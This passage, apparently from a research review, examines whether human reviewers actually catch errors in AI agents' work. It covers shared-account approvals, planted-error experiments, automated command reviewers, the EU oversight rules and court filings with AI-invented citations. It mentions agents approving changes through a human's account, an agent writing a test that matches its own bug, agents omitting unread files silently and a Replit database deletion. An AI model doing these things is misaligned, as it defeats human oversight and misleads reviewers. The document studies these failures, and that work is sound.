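Repository studies assume that an action taken from a human's account reflects a human's decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit analysis software, and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's security controls. The company had chosen to show auditors that someone other than the author approved each change.

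Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes to the main code had such an approval, not counting routine updates by a bot. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had worked on them. GitHub recorded all 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

Some of these approvals passed on a decision that Manji had made. Manji had left others to agents whose job was to look for faults, and kept no record of which were which. So nobody can now tell in which of the 71 cases a human made the decision. Uber was in a similar position when it could not show what its employees in Kraków had contributed.

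Two engineers at Manji's company also reviewed changes, and both answered a short survey. Asked on a five-point scale whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' work, one chose 3 and the other 4. The engineer who chose 3 said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided. This is a real human contribution, but a person who checks an agent's findings may not notice what the agent missed.

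This engineer twice approved a change on the condition that someone fix a related problem. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fixes. A reviewer who wants a fix made first has to select "Request changes" instead.

This evidence comes from one small company, where Manji managed the two engineers and directed the agents. But it shows that repository studies can overcount human review as well as undercount it. Manji also notes that since September 2026 GitHub's automated reviewer can give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. An organisation that wants evidence of a human decision would need to give agents separate accounts and have people approve through an account that no agent can use. Manji recommends this but had not yet tried it.

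### What developers say about reviewing agents' code

A developer who quickly approves an agent's work may have spent an hour planning it or just glanced at the screen. Dhanorkar and two fellow researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. The developers gave very unequal attention to four forms of oversight: control beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards.

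Some developers maintained detailed instructions and lists of forbidden actions, while others kept the default settings. Many put effort into planning and split large tasks into small pieces to make each result easier to check. The developers rarely watched an agent work. One found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it and start again with better instructions. They discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight.

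This agrees with the product logs, in which users interrupt few turns and make most of their corrections after a turn has ended. One reason, according to the interviews, is that developers could wait a moment and look at the result when a task was small.

The developers described two main difficulties with that result. First, they understood the code less well because they hadn't written it. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the agent's code worked. Second, whenever they asked for a correction, they had to check everything again because the agent might have changed something else. This second difficulty might help explain the extra rounds of review in the repository data.

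The developers read code more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some reviewed agents' code more strictly than a colleague's, which seems to conflict with the faster acceptance and sparser discussion on GitHub. The setting may explain the difference, since most of the 17 wrote software for a large company. They may also raise their objections directly with the agent, before there is a pull request to comment on.

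To save time, several developers judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, while others skimmed the agent's summary or looked only at the names and inputs of new functions. In the discount code example, a developer who relied on the plan would have missed the rewritten test, which wasn't in it.

Some developers trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. A log would record this as a thorough review. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, however, the developer had causal power but little epistemic access.

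Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, because confidentiality rules made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The twelve were on separate teams, and the other five described similar experiences, but one company's tools and habits could still have shaped the results. All 17 used agents regularly, and most worked at well-funded firms. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which is plausible, but they couldn't test it. They also asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, so it isn't surprising that the answers fell into similar categories.

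The tasks in the study were small, which may now be its most outdated feature. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to review in the morning, so the reviewer had neither watched the work nor seen it in small pieces. An engineer at another customer still checks each tool call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these success stories to promote its product, so they can't show what is typical.

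### Passing tests in place of reading

The most consequential shortcut is to check the test results instead of the code. One developer in the Microsoft study had the agent write code, run agreed tests and show the results, because the results were easier to review than the code. Another suggested that people could skip reading the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests.

Relying on tests can be reasonable because fatigue doesn't affect them and they can catch mistakes that a reader would overlook. They also give a reviewer evidence independent of the agent's description of its work, provided that someone other than the agent decided what to test.

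That condition often fails when the agent writes the tests too. Suppose the agent writes software that wrongly accepts a discount code the day after it expires, then adds a test that expects the software to accept it. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the software. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to know the shop's policy and compare the test with it.

Tests can also pass by luck. One of Manji's engineers reran an agent's test that had passed the automatic check, and it failed three times out of five. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they compared a change with something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. Reviews that only repeated the automatic checks added little.

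Projects don't seem to review the tests instead of the code, although that would make sense. Among projects that accept some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' pull requests for tests were accepted without human review, compared with 25% of those for bug fixes. For human pull requests, the share was 8% to 14%, depending on the type of change. Projects may consider tests low-risk because customers never use them directly. If developers then rely on those tests instead of reading the code, a mistake in the tests can pass through both checks.

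### Agents outside software development

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied agents in 26 fields, including finance, corporate services and health care. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or being piloted.

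Most of these agents worked in short stretches. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviewed teams had often limited their agents because they didn't consider them reliable enough to work alone. Like the developers who split up their work, these teams kept the pieces small enough to check. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance.

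The number of steps is only a rough measure of control, because one step can have large effects. The hiring agent, for example, could send 360 rejections in a single step. The survey ended in October 2025, and some of these teams may have loosened their limits since then.

Human evaluation was the most common way to check results. Of 31 respondents, 74% had experts, operators or users judge whether outputs were correct, and 52% had another model judge them. Many used both. But these figures include checks during development, so the survey doesn't show that a person approves 74% of agents' work before anyone uses it.

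One team described in the interviews has an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. California's SB 1120 regulates the insurers' side of this process. A second model rates how confident it is in each result, and experts review the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest, much as the recruiter reads some of the rejected applications.

Errors in this work also take longer to appear than errors in code, which tests can reveal quickly. According to Pan and colleagues, the team may learn of a mistake in an insurance request only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. A clinician who signs off such requests has no such tests, so if they skipped the patient's file, they would have little to check besides the agent's own account.

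The survey's respondents build agents and may not know how carefully their customers' staff check the results. The survey did not measure how long a check takes or how often it changes anything. So neither the survey nor the repository studies can show whether a nurse, a recruiter or a benefits officer checks an agent's finished work more closely than a developer does.

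## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether people refuse a plainly dangerous command when a coding agent asks permission to run it. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one such command among their ordinary permission prompts, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Experiments with planted errors can measure how many approvals were mistakes, which product logs can't. Several experiments have resembled final sign-off more closely than Anthropic's did. People in those experiments caught more errors, but often still missed around half or more.

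### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

Anthropic reported the two totals and how many commands each side stopped alone. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

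| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the testers would have stopped alone and six more than the automated reviewer would have alone.

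The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. They probably refused fewer because some commands look harmless to both people and models. This is a problem for any arrangement in which a model filters an agent's actions and a person checks the rest, because the remaining mistakes may be the ones that people find harder to see.

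The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the approvals, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. A company that cuts the number of prompts therefore won't necessarily get careful review.

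The testers also had no personal stake, since they weren't protecting their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that having a stake matters. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts do tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers, who have no stake in the tasks and try to finish as many as they can. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would at work, so real developers could do better or worse than 13.6%.

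Anthropic was testing its own product, though the vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automated reviewer.

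The test also measured a quick decision about a single command in the middle of a task. Someone reviewing a finished pull request sees the whole result and has no agent waiting for an answer. The 13.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many faulty pull requests people would reject.

### Finished code with a hidden fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation much closer to final sign-off. Thirty-six programmers each received six short Python tasks. An agent wrote the code, and the programmer could read, edit and run it, and question the agent, before handing the code over. In two of the six tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functionality.

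They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than the compulsory checks. In 23 cases, their only extra checks were general ones, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. A log that listed only the tests run and the questions asked would make many of the failed reviews look diligent.

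The programmers' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had caught a defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time was more informative, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they didn't. Part of that gap is presumably time spent repairing defects after finding them, so a minimum review time would not necessarily raise the detection rate.

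Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An employer that has to assign competent people to oversight under Article 26 should therefore look for knowledge of the work itself, and not assume that a frequent user of agents can review the agents' output.

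Which fault a task contained mattered at least as much, since the share of programmers who fixed it ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Because this range is so wide, an average such as 39% mostly reflects which faults the researchers chose. Gaube and colleagues list the detectability of errors among the conditions for effective oversight.

### Judging tests, plans and answers

Some developers check an agent's tests instead of its code, which works only if they can tell a good test from a bad one. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, every one paired with an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the result.

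Reviewers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were equally confident about both. The assertions were written by older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why the remaining ones should be easier to spot.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of work outside programming, using an agent that searches the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them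 found the right answer.

In the second study, participants returned to tasks that the agent had already finished to judge whether its answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the comparison is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is the same shortcut developers take when they approve code because the plan was sensible.

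The third study compared the agent's usual record of its steps with an improved design that linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised exactly 13 of 24 wrong answers with either design, so the gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The new design cut the time they took to find errors from 271 seconds to 230. But it also raised their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This is a poor trade-off for oversight, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

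Reviewing the plan beforehand may not make up for weak checks at the end. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as arranging a trip or exchanging currency, and then took part as it carried out the steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that taking part in planning does not lead people to trust an agent appropriately. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but the research is still a reason for caution about Claude Code users, who reject 39% of plans but may not be rejecting the right ones.

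*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues from earlier research that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that they need to supervise while the agents work. The newer experiments support the first claim better than the second. Anthropic's testers, who supervised an agent at work, did worse than the programmers who reviewed finished code. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but moving review earlier does not by itself improve it.

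### Recruiters and doctors

The experiment most similar to a recruiter reviewing a hiring agent's work took place in summer 2023, before companies had such agents. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some participants decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

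The participants followed the biased model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the biased model favoured men.

Automation bias doesn't explain this well, because the participants ignored both models much of the time. Even when a model's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. The participants overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences, so their many overrides did not remove the discrimination. An authority that looked only at override rates would have concluded that the participants were overseeing the models independently.

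EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes and clear guidelines on when to override a recommendation, which the participants had asked for. In interviews, the participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and a warning about biased software would not change that.

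Experiments with doctors have had mixed results:

- In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes, some doctors received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors and others received advice without them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and that those with the faulty advice scored significantly lower.
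- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake.
- In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system, cardiologists who oversaw it identified most of its invented findings, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. The combination made fewer errors overall.

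The 7% figure is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate would be higher among cases where the expert's first judgement was correct and the AI's advice was wrong. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which people who sign off an agent's finished work usually haven't done.

Wrong suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

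Expertise therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This makes it risky for an employer to assume that its own reviewers will match the detection rate from someone else's experiment, whether that rate is high or low.

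### Measures that might help reviewers

Researchers have tried several ways to make people catch more errors. Adding an automated reviewer produced the largest improvement, and several measures that sound sensible had little or no effect.

| Measure | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an automated reviewer | Anthropic | Dangerous commands stopped: 13.6% by people alone, 89.6% together |
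| Showing people their earlier mistakes | Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects fixed: 28% before, 51% after; no control group |
| Linking requirements to evidence | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers recognised: 13 of 24 with or without |
| Adding written explanations | Kaufman and Murali | No overall benefit; poor ones cut the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with good ones |
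| Paying a bonus for accuracy | Beck and colleagues (described below) | No consistent effect |

After their first three tasks, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* learned which of their solutions had failed. In the second round, they were no more likely to do additional checks, but they recognised more defects. One said the result had made them suspect a trap in the questions. This somewhat supports planting errors in a reviewer's normal work and telling them the results. But every programmer received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

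The effect of a reminder may also fade quickly. Some of the agent's mistakes caused the automatic checks to fail visibly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so the result is suggestive at best. If it holds, planting an error once a quarter would do little to keep reviewers attentive, though it would still measure their attention.

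Another approach is to make people reason for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, in a summary of earlier research, that this reduces over-reliance. Deciding first suits short judgements, such as whether to interview an applicant, better than pull requests, because a developer who had to write the code first would have no use for the agent. Before opening the agent's work, a developer could instead write down a few cases that the code must handle, such as a charge followed by a full refund.

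The same summary reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. This may be why the added comments on assertions didn't help, since programmers still had to work through the same logic to check them. A link to the exact line of a CV that the hiring agent relied on would be easier to check than a paragraph about the applicant's strengths.

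Reviewers can also accept more errors when flagging one takes slightly more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked emissions figures taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors.

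On many approval screens, approving takes one click but rejecting requires an explanation. An employer who wants written reasons as evidence of a real review should also require them for approvals. Otherwise, recruiters will have a reason to agree with the agent, since doing so avoids the paperwork.

There is less evidence on adding a second human reviewer. If two of Anthropic's testers had judged each command independently, at least one would have refused about 25% of the commands. Real pairs would probably refuse fewer, because both testers would tend to overlook the same ones and each might rely on the other. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes testing how far automated reviewers share an AI author's blind spots by planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the author, a related model and an independent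 one.

### Testing compliance by experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists and experiments as ways for an authority to check compliance with Article 14. A checklist is cheap and easy to audit, but an organisation can tick every item even if its overseers miss most errors.

The experiments illustrate this worry because both oversight arrangements would look fairly good on a checklist. The programmers had full power to change or reject the code and knew that the automatic checks were incomplete. The professionals who followed the biased hiring model had received a warning about it, which is roughly what the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias would require.

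An empirical test would have overseers work with the system for a set time and would record whether they detect problems, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. The paper lists several difficulties with such tests. They require money and expertise, which small companies may lack. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Repeating them could become expensive for companies that use agents, because providers often replace the underlying model.

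Some errors are also hard to define. A misread diploma is clearly a mistake, but people disagree about what makes a shortlist fair, and definitions of fairness can conflict. According to the paper, without concrete standards, companies could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

The paper suggests combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This would save money, but in the case of final sign-off, nominal oversight can clearly pass the checklist and so never trigger the experiment. It would be safer to decide by possible harm, testing reviewers wherever a missed error could deprive someone of a job, a loan or medical treatment, even if the paperwork is in order.

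### What a planted-error test of final sign-off would look like

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. An employer can avoid much of that problem by testing its own recruiters during their normal work. In a hypothetical test, the hiring agent holds all its emails until a recruiter signs, and the recruiter reads every proposed rejection.

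*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for testing AI-supported judgement in science that employers could adapt. It starts with an answer that someone has established independently, then introduces a single known error. In hiring, two experienced recruiters might agree that a past applicant clearly deserved an interview. The employer would then put that application back into the queue under another name, with an assessment that misreads the applicant's diploma and proposes a rejection. Someone outside the review would remove the planted cases after sign-off so that none affects a real applicant.

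The procedure also compares a neutral condition, in which some recruiters do their usual review, with an explicit audit, in which others know that the batch contains errors. If the first group finds 30% of the planted errors and the second finds 80%, the recruiters can spot the errors but don't normally look hard enough, so the employer should examine their workload and incentives. If both groups find 30%, the recruiters probably need more training or better information.

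The result would depend largely on which errors the employer plants. Some should be visible in the agent's summary, some should be visible only in the original application or the agent's log, and some should be omissions, such as a file the agent couldn't read and left out without saying so. If an automated reviewer checks the work first, the employer should plant errors that get past it. Anthropic's testers refused 15% of the commands the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so a test using errors that the automated reviewer catches would exaggerate what the human adds.

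The employer should count an error as caught only if the recruiter corrects it before the email goes out. The employer should also include sound rejections and record how many the recruiter wrongly reverses, because a recruiter who reversed every decision would catch every planted error. Discrimination needs a separate test using pairs of applications that differ only in name or nationality, since no single rejection would reveal it.

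Measuring a recruiter's detection rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a recruiter catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. The errors also have to be rare, or the recruiter will start to expect them. At one planted error in 50 applications and three minutes per application, 20 errors take 50 hours of review and 100 errors take 250. A large employer could spread this over several recruiters and months, but a small one could not and might have to rely on tests that the provider runs with several customers.

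The employer should tell recruiters that it plants errors, but not when. Knowing this will probably make them more careful, as suspecting a trap made the programmer more careful. The detection rate measured while the employer is planting errors may therefore not hold after it stops.

Planted errors also test reviewers only on mistakes that someone thought of. To complement such tests in AI research, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that a company record every real defect in AI-generated work and whether people found it during review, after review but before use, or only after use. A recruitment department could do the same with wrongful rejections revealed by complaints. It would learn about fewer cases than with planted errors, but they would be mistakes its agent actually made.

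No law sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so the employer should choose one before it sees the test results and work out how many applicants would still be wrongly rejected at that rate. If the agent wrongly rejects 18 of 360 people and the recruiter catches half of these mistakes, nine suitable applicants are still rejected. If the recruiter catches 80%, three or four are still rejected.

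## Case reports of approved work that turned out wrong

Court filings are the best-documented examples of people approving faulty AI work. US lawyers must check a filing before they sign it, yet courts keep finding filings that cite decisions an AI model invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by 23 November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases worldwide that involved invented material. Most of the US cases involve people who represented themselves, but several hundred involve lawyers.

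The AI in these cases was often a chatbot or a research tool rather than an agent, but the lawyer's position is much like that of someone who approves an agent's finished work. Three other incidents involve a consultancy's report at Deloitte, a deleted database at Replit and a false tip to the police at Anthropic. Case reports can show in detail how a review failed, but not how often reviews fail, because successful reviews go unreported.

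### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer, or the party if they have no lawyer, to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in a federal civil case (Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). By signing, a lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", the filing has no improper purpose and its legal arguments have a proper basis (quoted in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). Rule 11 therefore requires the signer to actually inquire, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to check a system.

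The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' professional duties to generative AI. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the opinion warns that submitting AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because each state sets the rules that bind its lawyers.

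Court filings are a favourable test of final sign-off because the reviewing lawyer is qualified, can check a citation by looking up the case and reading it, and is personally liable for mistakes. In December 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $7,500 and held that the signer is responsible for a brief's content whether or not AI wrote it (Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025)).

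Lawyers don't always take their signatures as seriously as courts do. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that they often sign court papers without considering what signing means.

### Citations added during review

The Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) describes a failed review step by step. Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 one of these lawyers drafted two routine motions and sent them to two partners for review. One partner asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added the results without looking them up. The first lawyer checked the partner's changes for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions.

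Five citations were wrong. One led to a maritime injury case unrelated to the motion. The prisoner's lawyers reported the problem on 15 May, eight days after the first motion and three days after the second.

Three people could have prevented this:

- The partner who added the citations knew where they came from, and also knew that the firm restricted such use of AI.
- The lawyer who signed did not know that ChatGPT was involved, but could see the new citations, which were marked as changes in the first motion. Searching for them would have been enough, as the judge found when looking for them later.
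- The other partner received the second motion for final approval and returned no changes.

The lawyer who signed told the court that they did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. The lawyer trusted a senior colleague and didn't know that a machine had produced the citations, so this was not automation bias. As a result, nobody reviewed the reviewer's own additions. The same thing could happen with a pull request if a developer reads it carefully, asks the agent for one more change and then accepts that change without reviewing it.

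The court publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It did not punish the firm or two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the court relied on its inherent powers because it considered Rule 11 inapplicable to motions about the exchange of evidence.

### When the other side misses the error too

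In Alabama, the opposing lawyers caught the mistake within days, but opposing lawyers don't always point out such errors. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration case decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the opening brief cited two decisions that never existed and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. The government's answering brief did not mention the fabricated citations, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

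The two lawyers for the immigrants blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. They eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission, and that they themselves had not checked the citations before filing (ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*). They may not have known about the AI when they filed, but looking up the cases would have exposed the fabrications anyway.

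On 3 June 2026 the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It said a lesser penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. Much of the penalty was therefore for what they told the court after filing, which gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit a mistake than to look for one before they file.

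An opponent who also relies on AI is an even less dependable check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. The law firm Steptoe reports that a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026 and barred two of them from that federal district for two years.

### What it costs to be caught

In October 2026 Vaquill analysed the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database. Lawyers appeared in 587 of them: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. Only 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These amounts include both fines and the other side's legal fees.

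A $3,000 fine may not be enough on its own to make checking citations worthwhile. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to check. At $300 an hour, checking them all costs $500. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case and courts catch half of these, a lawyer who never checks is caught once every 40 briefs on average. A $3,000 fine then averages $75 per brief, much less than the cost of checking.

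All of these numbers except the median fine are made up, and a lawyer who bills by the hour may be able to charge the client for the check. The numbers still help explain why the Alabama court wanted a penalty that would make such misuse of AI "unprofitable". A suspension that cost a lawyer $100,000 in lost work would average $2,500 per brief, but only if every lawyer who was caught was suspended.

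Courts also consider how much chance a person had to check the work. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but still took responsibility (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Leniency seems fair to the individual, but if courts often excuse late review, firms have less reason to send drafts early enough for someone to read them.

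The most severe penalties are usually for more than a missed check. Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer on 24 November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, including neglecting clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

### Does personal liability make lawyers check?

The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* thought the existing penalties had failed, reasoning that courts would see far fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers (Yellowhammer News' *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys*).

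A rising number of court cases over invented citations doesn't prove that liability fails to make lawyers check AI-assisted work. If a lawyer finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, no court hears about it. Suppose lawyers file 50,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 200,000 in the next, and courts find invented citations in 200 briefs the first year and 400 the second. The number of cases has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.4% to 0.2%. Liability could be making most lawyers check their citations, while the recorded cases come from the few who don't.

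Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, doesn't cover undetected errors either. Charlotin limits it to decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and generally found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The total therefore also depends on how often opponents check for such material and whether judges write about what opponents find.

There is some evidence that liability has limits. In March 2026, eight months after *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Northern District of Alabama dealt with invented citations again in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), where the lawyer admitted a "lack of diligence". One repeat can't show that the earlier order had no effect on other lawyers. A more general problem is lack of time. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in court records that lawyers give this as a reason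 for not checking carefully. Liability doesn't give lawyers more time, although it may persuade them to spend less of it on other things.

The number of new cases has recently fallen. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. According to Robert, Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If that is right, the count could fall even if lawyers check no more than before, because their drafts contain fewer invented cases.

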